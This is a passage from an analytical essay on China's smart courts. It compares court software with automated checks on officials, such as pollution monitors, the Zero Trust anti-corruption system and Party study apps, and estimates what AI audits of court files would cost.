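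Software could have solved only part of that problem. A platform can flag an unusual draft for a division chief, but it can't make him willing to argue with the judge. Fan's interviewees also said they often couldn't explain what the data they collected meant for how judges handled cases. Fan attributes the return of review to this lack of usable information and to weak incentives. Several managers in primary courts, however, disputed the official diagnosis, and one said quality and efficiency had improved after judges gained more power.

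Leaders' wish for political judgment explains more of what they added. The head of one management office told Fan that young judges knew the law well but didn't know how to view a case politically or handle its social effects. Review was mainly meant to teach them this. That is one official's opinion, but it fits the checklist that leaders use. Consistency software could not have taught these skills, because it learns from past judgments and can't show what this month's policy requires or whether a lawful ruling might provoke a protest. A newer language model could probably give useful advice on such questions if given the current policy, but leaders might still want a person to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

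Review also had causes largely unrelated to software. Fan finds that courts tightened management around 1999, around 2010 and again in 2023, each time after giving judges more power. The first two rounds came before any smart court existed. In 2023 the courts were also restricting public access to judgments, and Fan suggests that leaders relied more on internal supervision as outside scrutiny weakened. The courts might therefore have brought back review even with much better software.

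In practice, the two methods support each other. Software can select drafts, hold them until a leader responds and record who approved them, so leaders can review more drafts than they could on paper. The leaders supply the judgment that the software lacks, but the combination still depends on their honesty. A court president whose promotion depends on a low appeal rate now has a say in draft judgments, and may prefer a compromise that both parties will tolerate to a correct ruling that one of them will appeal.

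## Automated checks on other Chinese officials

Judges may be unusually hard to supervise with software, because people can honestly disagree about what a correct judgment is. The Chinese authorities have also automated checks on other officials, and some of those officials' work looks easier to verify. They have connected air-pollution monitors to a national network, searched officials' finances for signs of corruption, and recorded how much political study Party members do. If officials get around these checks too, the difficulty of verifying legal judgments explains less of the courts' problems than it seems to.

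### When pollution readings became automatic

Chinese cities used to report their own air-pollution figures, and their leaders had good reason to want low ones. Between 2012 and 2014 the central government introduced monitors that send readings automatically in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, by the economists Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, studies this change. The American Economic Association summarizes the paper in *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

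They used news reports to find the exact date of the switch in 123 cities, which had 654 monitoring stations in total. They then compared the levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometers across) reported before and after that date. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Changing the monitors does not change the pollution itself, so a jump in the reported figure on that date suggests that the city had been understating it.

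After automation, reported PM10 rose by an average of 28.2 micrograms per cubic meter, roughly 30% of the new average. This implies that cities had been reporting about 66 micrograms when the true figure was about 94. The estimated increase was above zero in more than 70% of the cities and statistically significant in 33, so the cheating went well beyond a few places. If the new monitors read higher than the old ones for technical reasons, the figures would probably have risen in nearly every city. Residents seem to have noticed the new figures, because online searches for face masks and air filters increased.

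None of the court studies shows an effect this clear. In the compliance model described earlier, sensors and a data connection made false reports much easier to detect and took away most of the mayors' control over the odds of detection, without any AI.

Some officials still invent figures when they supply the data themselves. Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, describes how the city of Nanning inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan. The city put prices on 15 plots of land that three state-owned companies had received for free, recorded the companies' payments as revenue, and then returned the money as "compensation". One plot went through this process as many as 18 times.

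### Cotton yarn and mist cannons

In Xi'an, local environmental officials interfered with the air going into a monitor rather than with its data connection. According to a case summary on InforMEA, an environmental law portal, the monitoring station moved to a university roof in February 2016. One defendant used the move to get the key and memorize the password. He and others then repeatedly stuffed the sampling machines with cotton yarn, and two of them deleted surveillance footage. The station kept sending hourly readings to the national monitoring center, as designed.

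The center noticed during an audit that the figures were unusually low. On the evening of March 5, the station's PM10 reading fell 41% in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose 14%. A court jailed five people for 15 to 22 months. The judgment became a guiding case, so judges elsewhere should treat blocking a sampler as the crime of disrupting a computer system.

The environment ministry then brought all 1,436 of its monitoring stations under central control and denied local authorities access, according to SowetanLIVE's *China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring* (2018). But in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, people tampered with six stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. According to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*, the head of the city's environmental bureau had asked an official to find ways to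 "beautify" the readings. The organizers promised their helpers 3,000 yuan a month and gave them masks, hats and gloves to hide their identities.

As in Xi'an, the national center spotted the abnormal data, according to China Daily, but this time the tampering had gone on for almost a year. Detection may have taken this long because comparing a station with its neighbors works less well when someone has interfered with several stations in the same city.

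Officials in Shizuishan, in the Ningxia region, ran a mist cannon, which sprays fine water droplets to clear the air, around a national monitoring station on top of the local environmental bureau's building. They didn't need to touch the monitor. China Daily's *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* describes how the water ran down the walls and froze. Pictures of the ice-covered building went viral, and the authorities punished two officials.

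### Cleaning the air around the monitor

Better locks would not have stopped the mist cannon, and cities have found less conspicuous ways to lower pollution around the monitors. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used satellite estimates of pollution across China from 2008 to 2017. Before monitoring was automated, pollution had followed similar trends within 3 kilometers of a monitor and farther away. Afterward, it was 3.2% lower near the monitors than in the unmonitored areas. The effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant.

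Some cities did this openly. In 121 policy documents, 72 cities listed measures to be taken near the monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust suppression. Satellite heat readings showed a 10.1% drop in the probability of industrial activity close to monitors, relative to unmonitored areas. The pollution gap was larger in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system and in cities whose leaders had better prospects of promotion. Once officials could no longer fake the average, they seem to have switched to improving the air near the monitors used to calculate it.

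People who live near monitors do breathe slightly cleaner air, so this isn't pure deception. *Informed Enforcement* (2024) also concludes that real-time monitoring makes officials more accountable to their superiors, especially where data are hard to manipulate. But a regulator who relies only on the monitors will overestimate how much a city's air has improved.

Local governments may also win over the people who look after the equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a conference presentation, looks at what happened after "related procurement", which apparently means government purchases from firms connected with the monitoring stations. Compared with polluters farther away, those near a station became 44% less likely to face enforcement for excessive air pollution. Satellite measures of pollution did not change, so cleaner air doesn't explain the drop in enforcement.

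Beijing is still tightening the rules. State Council regulations in force since January 2026 forbid officials to falsify public monitoring data or hint that someone else should. But in September 2026 the environment minister called fraud by monitoring agencies a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

Satellites should help the central government check on local officials because a mayor can't tamper with them. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site environmental checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025 while the rate at which they found problems rose, which officials credit to satellites, AI and big data. The rate should rise if inspectors now go where a satellite has already detected a possible problem. With 40% fewer visits, it would have to rise by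 about two thirds for inspectors to find as many problems as before.

### Why air is easier to check than a judgment

The amount of dust in the air doesn't depend on who reports it. A second monitor, a neighboring station or a satellite can measure roughly the same thing, and the mayor doesn't control all of them. If their readings differ by more than the normal error, at least one is wrong. The auditors in Xi'an could tell something was wrong without knowing anything about local politics or the defendants' motives.

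A judgment in a loan dispute can't be checked against a second reading of this kind, because another judge with the same file might decide the other way in good faith. Comparing the judgment with those in similar cases doesn't solve this. In a city where all but one of the judges favor local firms, the comparison would flag the honest judge's rulings as errors.

Some facts about a court case, like air pollution, can be checked against physical evidence or records. A bank record can show whether a debtor has paid, and a visit to the building can show whether a tenant has moved out. Automated checks should work better on these facts than on whether the judge was right to order the payment or the eviction.

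### The "Zero Trust" anti-corruption system

Corruption is somewhere in between, because a bribe either happened or didn't, but the people involved hide it. Stephen Chen (2019), in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off for being too efficient?*, described a system designed to detect corruption by combining data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal control bodies developed it, and its researchers called it "Zero Trust". It could reportedly search more than 150 protected central and local government databases.

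The system mapped officials' social relationships and looked for events such as an unusual rise in savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in a relative's name. It calculated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if it passed a set limit. The system could also check one source against another. For instance, if a village had received money for a road, satellite images could help show whether anyone had built it.

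Zero Trust had reportedly caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Chen also gives an estimate of more than 1.4 million Party members and government employees disciplined nationwide over roughly the same period. The trial covered 30 counties and cities, or 1% of the country's administrative area, and a proportional share of the national total would be about 14,000 people, more than Zero Trust caught. But these places were relatively poor and isolated and may have had fewer officials than average, so it isn't clear whether the system found more corruption than ordinary inspectors would have.

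The trial used remote places partly to avoid provoking large-scale resistance, but officials there still resisted. According to the researchers, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, switched the system off. A disciplinary official in Xiushui county, Jiangxi, said no officials were willing to provide the data, though they usually did so under "a bit of pressure". Some objected that no law authorized a computer to search sensitive databases. That objection suited anyone with something to hide, but it was also fair, because whoever runs such a system learns a great deal about colleagues and their families.

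Nearly all of this account comes from one newspaper report that relies on unnamed researchers and officials. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, Hunan, was the only person involved who spoke under his own name. His agency still used the system. He said it was under enormous pressure, and that people checked the results and always made the final decision. None of the local authorities responded to Chen's questions.

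The researchers also had a reason to blame resistance rather than their own software. One admitted that the software gave poor explanations for its conclusions, so some counties may have dropped it because checking its alerts took too much work. It is plausible that officials got rid of Zero Trust because it was too efficient, but nobody has confirmed this.

### After Zero Trust

Zero Trust has no documented successor, but the Party is still pursuing automated checks on officials. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes the use of tools such as the language model DeepSeek in China's anti-corruption work. In January 2026 the Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection called for more digital supervision and stressed that the technology must be used lawfully (Yang Zekun, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). Clear legal authority would remove one of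 the objections officials raised in Xiushui.

Zhejiang province has a narrower system that looks for fraud in public bidding. Its alerts led investigators to several confirmed cases of bribery and bid rigging, according to the OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026). In one case, 26 companies bid for a lighting project. The winner had no obvious advantage but scored far above average, which the software flagged as a sign that someone had fixed the result.

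Xiong, in *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, reports that such systems in Zhejiang have produced 198,000 serious alerts, 73% of which proved correct, and that the authorities recovered 1.409 billion yuan. That would be about 145,000 correct alerts, with an average of just under 10,000 yuan recovered for each. Most of them therefore probably concerned small sums or irregularities that involved no financial loss, and the 73% can't be taken as the share of alerts that exposed a corrupt official.

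Bidding records are also easier to obtain than family bank records, because the government already holds them and an official who refuses to share them looks suspicious. This may be why a system like Zhejiang's can survive where Zero Trust struggled, although it will miss bribes that don't show up in bidding data.

### Points for political study

The Party also uses software to check on its own members. *The Iron Fist in a Digital Glove* (Ningjie Zhu, 2025) describes "Intelligent Party Building", a collection of digital platforms for the Party's 95 million members. Members use them to pay dues, request leave, watch lectures and take quizzes, and the platforms permanently record who took part. Poor performance can bring a warning, public criticism or an entry in a member's file that damages their career.

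The best-known app, Xuexi Qiangguo ("Study to Make China Strong"), came out in January 2019. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that it tracks how long people spend reading quotations and watching videos of Xi Jinping, and awards points for taking quizzes and sharing articles. Some users said they felt pressured to download it, and others hoped it would help their careers. Government offices ordered Party members to install it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019).

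People began cheating to earn points within weeks. The China Project's *To earn points on China's little red app* (2019) is a first-hand account by someone who downloaded a cheat tool from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Departments used the points for leaderboards, and many Party members in government and state-owned companies had to earn them. Mai also reported in *Mao Zedong's 'little red book' gets modern twist with mobile app* that many users had found ways to cheat.

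An employee in Henan province told Bitter Winter, a magazine critical of the Party, that the app's operators responded with time limits. He said he saw a doctor answer quiz questions for more than ten minutes while ignoring a patient. This is one anecdote from a hostile source, but it suggests how a measure against cheating can take up more of honest users' time. These accounts date from the app's first months, and none shows how common faking was or whether it has continued.

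### Why the points say little about loyalty

Even honest points would say little about loyalty, because the Party made them compulsory. Suppose that 80% of an office's members are loyal. If the app were voluntary, perhaps 30% of the loyal members and 5% of the others would study every day. Loyal members would then make up 24 of every 25 daily users, or 96%. Once the office demands a daily score, perhaps 90% of the loyal members and 85% of the others reach it. Now the chance that a member with a good score is loyal is:

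(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.85) = 0.72 / 0.89 ≈ 81%

Without the score, the office would have guessed that 80% of members are loyal. A bad score isn't much more useful than a good one, since about 73% of the members who miss the target are also loyal and may only be busy. Cheating tools make the score even less informative, because a disloyal member with a script can outscore a loyal one who reads the articles.

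The Party may care less about belief than about obedience, and the app does provide some information about obedience. A member who does a dull task every day because a superior demands it shows a willingness to comply, at least when little is at stake. But the Party can't learn from this what the same person would do if an order were risky or if local leaders wanted something else.

### What the comparison adds to the evidence from courts

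The three systems differ in ways that also matter for courts:

| System | Who controls the sensor | Can someone check the truth independently? | Can the officials it watches block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution monitors | The central government, with contractors who maintain the stations | Yes, with neighboring stations and satellites | No, but some tampered with samplers or cleaned up nearby |
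| Zero Trust | Party disciplinary bodies, which needed data from other officials | Partly, if investigators follow up the alert | Reportedly yes, in at least three places |
| Party-member apps | The Party runs the platform, but members hold the phones | Participation, to some extent; loyalty, hardly at all | Rarely, but they can fake activity |
| Court platforms | Local courts choose many settings and staff enter much of the data; One Network gives Beijing direct access | Often for dates and payments, seldom for whether a judgment is right | They can't refuse One Network, but they can underuse local tools |

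Officials outside the courts also gamed their measures. They found easy ways to get a better pollution average or study score, much as courts did with their closing rates. But it is harder for an outsider to prove that a reported result is wrong in judging than in pollution monitoring.

The monitors also worked better because Beijing controlled them and could have people jailed for interfering. Zero Trust needed the cooperation of the local governments it was investigating. One Network is more like the monitors in this respect, because every court must use it. But to find a judgment that wrongly favors the mayor's firm, Beijing would need something to compare it with, like the readings from the neighboring station in Xi'an. It could ask judges in another province to decide a sample of cases from the same files without knowing the original results. This would take a lot of judges' time, and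 Beijing would again be relying on officials.

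## Who gained power, and how much the technology contributed

In the six cases from the courts, court leaders gained influence most often. These are the presidents and division chiefs, who also signed off on judgments before the responsibility reform. The Supreme People's Court gained less, and what it gained was mostly information. The table compares these cases with the checks on other officials.

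| Case | Degree of bypass | Who sets the rules | Whose discretion shrank | Whose grew | Quality of evidence | Resistance or gaming found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yibin and Jiangxi platforms | Monitoring, with some steering when Yibin freezes a case | City and provincial courts, within national rules | Judges, and leaders who must now respond on the record | Court leaders and the courts above them | Official reports on model cases; weak on effects | Low use in Jiangxi; judges reluctant to object |
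| Similar-case search and alerts | Steering | Supreme People's Court for searches; often local courts for alerts | Front-line judges | Court leaders who hear the justifications | Fieldwork and interviews, no effect sizes | Thin search reports; judges hide or avoid their use of guiding cases |
| Shanghai's 206 system | Steering | Shanghai's agencies, under a central Party order | Police over evidence, judges over sentences | Prosecutors | Real case data, but no fair comparison group | Little public evidence; officials can blame the system |
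| Shenzhen's language model | Replaces much drafting; may steer | Shenzhen's intermediate court and its supplier | Unclear | Possibly judges, who can justify more results | About 20 interviews and the court's own figures | Early reluctance, which mostly faded |
| One Network and Faxin | Monitoring; steering is possible but undocumented | Supreme People's Court | Local leaders, over what Beijing learns | Supreme People's Court | Official accounts | Some judges kept using paper files |
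| Scores and review by superiors | Monitoring and steering, largely by people | Supreme People's Court for indicators, court leaders for targets | Front-line judges | Court leaders | Interviews with managers | Refused, split and refiled cases |
| Checks on other officials | Monitoring | Central ministries and Party bodies | Local officials, over what they report | Central regulators, for pollution | Strong for pollution, weak for the rest | Tampering, switched-off software, cheating tools |

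No system in the table takes a disputed decision away from the official responsible for it. The only strong evidence of an effect is for the pollution monitors, which did not need AI.

### From Beijing down to the courtroom

The Party leadership started much of this. Zheng, in *China's Grand Design of People's Smart Courts* (2020), argues that the courts adopted advanced technology because the party-state pushed them to, as part of a wider plan for industry and government. In 2018, for example, the science ministry gave three law schools a total of about 142 million yuan to develop court technology with local courts and companies. But local courts and their suppliers chose many of the settings that affect individual cases.

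The Supreme People's Court mostly gained a quicker view of backlogs and trends. Provincial high courts are closer to individual cases, but they still depend on other provincial departments for money and posts, so they can't always act on what they see.

Court presidents gained power within their own courts, but they also came under closer scrutiny from higher courts. They and their division chiefs receive the alerts, hear the justifications and read the drafts. In Yibin, the platform also records when they fail to act.

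Shanghai's prosecutors gained influence over sentences, but the 206 system restricts them too. According to Zheng, the prosecutors' version contains thresholds for arrest and prosecution in 71 types of offense. A prosecutor who approves an arrest against the software's advice may have to justify the decision or face an accountability check. Zheng mentions no such check on prosecutors who decline to approve an arrest, so the rule may also protect suspects.

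Software firms gained income and a part in writing the rules. According to Zheng, iFlytek's court business took in 459 million yuan in the half-year reported in July 2019, up 32% from the previous half-year. Courts' own technicians can fix computers but can't design algorithms. The South China Morning Post reports that Shenzhen's system will go into dozens more cities. If it does, one city's court and its supplier will have shaped how judges in those cities write judgments.

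Zheng also asks whether courts can be unbiased when their suppliers appear before them. Win rates alone wouldn't show whether they are. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Court Capture, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration*, mention figures circulating online that show Tencent, a supplier to the courts, winning 88% of its cases in its home district. But ByteDance, which isn't among the suppliers Zheng lists, reportedly won 98% in its own.

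In an interview with Tim Wang, *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, Columbia law professor Benjamin Liebman said that black-box software shifts power to whoever writes the algorithm. He added that China lacks the independent media and civil society groups that scrutinize such software in the United States. The people who maintain the software matter most when policy changes. In 2007, China moved away from harsh anti-crime campaigns and toward fewer executions. Software trained on the older judgments would have kept suggesting the harsher sentences until someone corrected it.

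Front-line judges lost the most freedom, but they gained some protection. Zheng points out that a judge can defend a decision against criticism of its "social effects" by showing that it matches similar cases. This matters a lot to judges who have lifelong responsibility for their decisions. Scoring protects them less. Zheng describes a workload formula that uses a judge's education, years of service and "level of mastery of judicial art" to calculate a score that affects the judge's career. Someone has to rate that mastery, and if court leaders do, they can influence a score that looks objective.

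### Other reasons control tightened

The smart courts arrived alongside several changes that could have produced similar results without them:

- The anti-corruption campaign made it riskier to ask for favors or grant them. Investigators, not software, caught the official who had interfered in the cement dispute described earlier.
- From 2014, provinces began taking over lower courts' budgets and appointments, which weakened the mayor's hold on judges.
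- The same round of reforms cut the number of judges by 43%, according to Zheng. If the weaker ones left, judgments could have become more consistent for that reason alone.
- The Supreme People's Court opened circuit courts, which are branches of that court in the provinces.
- Xi Jinping's consolidation of power made it harder for local leaders to resist any central order.

Publishing judgments online may also have helped judges resist pressure. Liebman says that a judge under pressure could reply that the decision was going online, so he couldn't help even if he wanted to. Courts need only an ordinary website for this, not AI.

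Xi's consolidation of power is the hardest of these to test because it reached every court at about the same time. It may also explain some of the others. Drawing on earlier research, Liu and colleagues suggest that local governments would probably have strongly opposed the transfer of budgets and appointments if Beijing had tried it in the more decentralized decades before 2013. The same may be true of platforms that record what local leaders do. If so, the software is partly a result of central power, and anyone who simply compared courts before and after they installed it would credit the software with what politics had already achieved.

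### What provincial control achieved without AI

The transfer of control over budgets and appointments is easier to study because it reached courts at different times. It began in 152 local courts in 2014 and had reached over 70% of China's courts by the end of 2021. Liu and colleagues used this schedule for a difference-in-differences study, which compares changes in outcomes at courts that had the reform with changes over the same period at courts that did not yet have it.

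Their data covered more than 6 million lawsuits between firms, and they concentrated on those in which an outside firm sued a local one. They measured who won by how the judge split the court fees, which the losing party normally pays. If the outside plaintiff had to pay 40% of the fees, they counted the local defendant as having won 40%. Local defendants' average win rate was 45% before the reform and fell by 3.3 percentage points after it. Defendants' win rate showed no such change in disputes between two local firms, so the reform hadn't simply made judges harder on defendants.

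Among cases filed in the six months before a court's reform, the researchers also compared those decided just before it with those decided just after. The same judges ruled less favorably for local firms after the reform, and the difference was larger than the main estimate. The main estimate is probably too low because the reform changed who sued. Outside firms brought 6.3% more cases, and the new plaintiffs tended to be smaller and to face larger opponents, which makes cases harder to win.

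Other results make it unlikely that judges stopped favoring local firms and began selling judgments to the highest bidder instead. Outside plaintiffs appealed 15.4% less often, and judges became 24.7% more likely to grant these plaintiffs' requests to examine evidence or call an expert. Local defendants' appeals didn't increase, and cases took no longer.

The estimate held when the researchers controlled for the circuit courts, the cut in the number of judges, and visits by central anti-corruption inspectors. These factors don't seem to explain the result, although inspection visits are only a rough measure of the whole anti-corruption campaign.

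The study doesn't control for court software. Liu and colleagues list AI assistance with sentencing among the changes of the period, and say that most of those changes were introduced nationwide, simultaneously and within three years. Smart courts don't fit that description well, because cities and provinces built them on their own schedules. Still, software probably explains little of the drop in local firms' win rate. The estimate allows for a separate trend in each province, which should absorb much of the effect of a province-wide system like Jiangxi's. Sentencing tools don't apply to commercial lawsuits, and matching tools trained on a city's old judgments would have preserved the bias toward local firms.

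The reform worked by changing judges' incentives. Before it, judges who ruled more often for local defendants were more likely to be promoted, and afterward they were not. In the earlier compliance model, this reduces the gain from disobeying Beijing without changing the chance of being caught. The official in that model gained 10 from doing the mayor a favor and faced an expected penalty of 5. If the mayor no longer controls his promotion and the favor is worth only 4, he complies without any new monitoring.

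Beijing gained only some of the power that mayors lost. Local defendants' win rate fell by 5.3 percentage points against plaintiffs from other counties in the same province, but by only 1.8 points against plaintiffs from other provinces. The reform also had less effect where the local leader had once worked for the provincial government. Provincial officials, who know less about individual judges, became slightly more likely to promote weaker ones. Better monitoring might help with that last problem, which suggests software could be more useful alongside such a reform than in place of it.

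Lei and Li's difference-in-differences study of listed companies' lawsuits from 2012 to 2018 also found that moving control upward reduced judicial bias. However, Zhu (2024), in *The Fall of the Patron Saint of Justice*, uses transfers of judges between levels of court to argue that courts are more open to patronage than many people assume, because such transfers can create ties between an appeal judge and the trial judges below.

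### Studies of the software itself

There appears to be no sound study, at least in English, that isolates the effect of smart courts on variation in sentencing, on appeals or on local bias. The figures from Shanghai, Shenzhen and One Network come from comparisons in which factors other than the technology could explain the results. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*, acknowledge that there is no empirical proof that the Faxin platform makes outcomes more consistent.

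A preliminary paper, *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025), comes closest to measuring the technology's effect. Zuo analyzed 66 million case documents from provinces where software replaced staff in assigning cases to judges between 2014 and 2020. Some provinces chose random assignment, and others chose a machine-learning system that matches cases with judges. Random assignment led to modest declines in courts' performance and in the effort judges put into their judgments, perhaps because complex cases no longer went to more experienced judges. Neither changed much under the machine-learning system.

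Appeals and reversals are part of Zuo's performance measure, so the results are some evidence about appeals. But assignment software decides who hears a case, and the results don't extend to tools that influence the judge's decision. The paper also doesn't test whether division chiefs lost influence, which matters most for power. A chief who can't choose the judge loses a quiet way to influence the result, but performance figures wouldn't show whether that has happened. Zuo thinks the machine-learning system largely copied earlier assignments. If some of those were favors, the system may have learned to repeat them.

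Liu and colleagues' method would work well for studying deviation alerts. A researcher who knew when each court switched on its alerts could check whether sentences became more similar, or outside plaintiffs won more often, than in courts that didn't have alerts yet. The main obstacle is missing data. In the later years of their study, which ended in 2021, fewer than 10% of first-instance civil judgments were missing from the public website. Courts have since published far less, and a researcher couldn't assume that the missing cases resemble the rest.

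For now, the best guess is that software has helped most with enforcing deadlines and keeping records, which a computer can check directly. The best-measured change in how Chinese judges decide cases came from changing who pays and promotes them.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

In *Automating Fairness*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) warn that AI could weaken judges' authority and create new blind spots in the state's view of its own officials. They agree that technology strengthens social control, but think incomplete data and untested algorithms complicate the usual picture of China as a model of digital authoritarianism. According to Papagianneas and Junius, Stern, Liebman and colleagues also see smart courts more as a way to win political credit for technological achievements than as a way to run courts better.

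Zheng takes the project more seriously as a change in how courts work. He argues that it tightens the hierarchy and makes the law more formal, because software finds patterns in past judgments and holds judges to them. The evidence supports each side in different courts. Jiangxi's little-used platform and the near-universal adoption figures seem to be for show, but alerts that stop a judge from proceeding until a leader is satisfied appear to give leaders control over judges.

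Zheng and Liebman also disagree about who is behind the use of AI in the courts. Zheng says the courts did not take the initiative, while Liebman says they are imposing AI on themselves. Both are partly right, since the Party ordered the 206 system and the Supreme People's Court wrote the search rule. The distinction hardly matters to a county judge, because the order comes from above either way.

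A third factual dispute concerns judges' autonomy. Luo writes that it is shrinking, even in routine cases. Papagianneas and Junius think courts can become more autonomous while the Party keeps the means to intervene. The disagreement depends partly on which period is used for comparison. Many judges have more freedom than when a division chief signed every judgment, but probably less than in the years just after the responsibility reform.

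Stern and colleagues' warning about blind spots has held up well. Litigants told Luo, for example, that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unusual claims. No alert would catch this, because a claim that never enters the system leaves no judgment for a higher court to monitor.

Other disagreements are about values. Papagianneas and Junius read the courts' plans, rules and model cases to learn why officials call automation fair. As they interpret it, the official view is that only the Party can identify the common good, and that an outcome is fair if it serves that good, for instance by preserving social stability. In this view, procedures matter because they lead to such outcomes. Applying them identically in every case is fair because it leaves less room for a judge's feelings or friendships. A leader's intervention in a sensitive case can also be fair, as long as it follows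 the rules.

They therefore criticize Stern and colleagues for treating closer oversight and reduced discretion as unwelcome side effects, even though the authorities wanted both. They are right about the aim, but an intended effect can still be harmful. Their sources are official documents, which can't show that judges or litigants share this idea of fairness.

*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) finds that Chinese courts define "transparent" and "reliable" AI differently from American, British and Australian courts. In China, a system is transparent if supervisors can read it, whereas in the other three countries the parties must be able to contest its output. "Reliable" in China means dependable across the whole system, under central oversight, rather than accurate in the individual case. By the Chinese definition, Shanghai's 206 system can be transparent even though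 defense lawyers have no access to it.

Better evidence would settle only part of this disagreement. If an experiment showed that alerts had halved the variation in sentences, officials who equate standardization with fairness, a view Papagianneas and Junius describe, would call the courts fairer. Stern and colleagues, who question that view, would want to know how many of the unusual sentences that disappeared had been justified exceptions. But neither side would have reason to call the alerts a success if they had made a city's judges more consistent in favoring the mayor's firms.

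## Which findings would hold for more capable AI

Weak software caused some of the problems in China's smart courts, and better models are already fixing those. Other problems came from the people around the software: local staff wrote the records, leaders wanted exceptions, and rulings such as evictions went unenforced. More capable AI would change some of these problems too, but often by shifting them to other people.

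### What better models have already fixed

| Weakness found in the courts | State in 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for similar cases gave poor matches | Language models compare meanings as well as keywords, so they should do much better, but no court has published a test | Unpublished cases, and reasons that judges left out of their judgments |
| Models cited the wrong article of law | Searching a statute database has nearly ended invented citations in Shenzhen | Choosing between two real articles that might both apply |
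| Files were too long to follow | Some judges use the model in complex company cases, though others doubt its value there | Documents missing from the file |
| Checking every case cost too much | No longer a serious obstacle, as the estimate below shows | Acting on the findings |

The evidence that earlier findings no longer hold is strongest for citations, where retrieval has made LawBench's early scores look dated. The judges' complaints about complex files may also be out of date, since John Zhuang Liu, the law professor who studies Shenzhen's system, did his main round of interviews in 2024.

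AI that reads better also removes a limit that shaped Yibin's platform. Its designers had to turn "sensitive case" into a list of yes-or-no questions because the software couldn't handle anything vaguer. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal scholars long assumed someone would have to translate laws into code before a computer could follow them, but that current models can reason about laws in their ordinary wording. Such a model could read the tenant's letters in the hotel dispute and notice the threat of a protest, even if no checklist mentioned hotels. Beijing could also have it ask the same question about every case in the country, so a local court could no longer avoid attention by setting its threshold at 100 plaintiffs instead of 50. This would help the central government, provided that documents such as the tenant's letters are in the case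 file.

### The price of reading everything

Chinese courts handled 37.486 million cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the March 2026 work report. At an hour per file, reading them all would take about 18,700 human auditors, each working 2,000 hours a year.

The cost of an AI audit depends partly on how long the files are. In a 2026 tender, Changning Court, a district court in Shanghai, planned for 33,000 case files and 7.885 million electronic pages, or about 240 pages per file. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. The other two inputs to the estimate are assumptions: 1,000 tokens per page and a price of $1 per million tokens read.

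37.486 million cases × 240 pages × 1,000 tokens ≈ 9 trillion tokens

9 trillion tokens × $1 per million ≈ $9 million

If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of analysis per case at $5 per million, the total is about $10 million, or 27 cents per case.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Changning is one urban court, and files elsewhere may be much shorter. The courts would also have to run the model on their own closed network, which might cost more than a public service. But even if prices were five times higher and the model read every file ten times, the bill would be about $500 million, or $13 per case, which a central government that badly wanted to read everything could afford.

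In the compliance model from earlier, an official gains 10 by disobeying and loses 100 if caught. If software catches 20% of the deviations that reach the record, disobeying pays once he keeps more than half of them off it. Suppose a full audit catches 90% of recorded deviations. He now has to keep about 89% of them off the record:

(1 − 0.89) × 0.9 × 100 ≈ 10

Cheap AI audits of written records could deter a lot of careless favoritism, even though they would miss private conversations. This assumes that superiors punish everything the audits find and that the audits raise few false alarms.

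AI could also do some of the follow-up that the Supreme People's Court lacks the staff for, such as comparing flagged cases with bank records and related lawsuits. If the audit flagged 1% of cases, spending 100 times as much on each of them as on an ordinary case would add only another $10 million. Someone would still have to question the court president and decide whether to punish him.

A model can't make a file true by rereading it. Under a tender from Shanghai's Songjiang court, contractors scan the evidence that the parties and their lawyers hand over, straighten the images, and check for missing or duplicate pages. They may miss no more than one page in 10,000. These checks establish only that the scan matches the paper, so a forged contract would still go into the file.

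### Will judges keep finding the facts?

In his June 2026 interview with Yicai, Liu predicted that Shenzhen's routine, in which the judge decides, the model drafts and the judge revises, won't change for at least ten years. He said AI can't yet judge the facts of a case, and he expects this to remain a bottleneck for a long time. He added that even if AI could judge the facts, China's rules on judicial responsibility would keep a human in charge.

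The first reason looks weaker than the second. Finding facts partly means comparing documents, which AI already does. In the loan case that the Shenzhen authorities publicized, the system found the discrepancies between the agreements. Finding facts also means deciding whom to believe when the documents don't settle the question. Ten years seems too long an estimate for this, because a model could compare a witness's story with every page of the file and with the recording of the hearing, which many Chinese courts already make. A model can also suggest ways to get new evidence, such as asking for a bank statement or visiting a building, but it needs legal authority to obtain the statement and a person or a robot to make the visit.

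Published tests provide little evidence on any of this, because researchers usually give the model a settled statement of the facts and ask only for the result. A better test would use old cases in which the truth came out later, perhaps through a DNA match or a bank record. Researchers could give a model only the original file and compare its findings with those of the trial judges.

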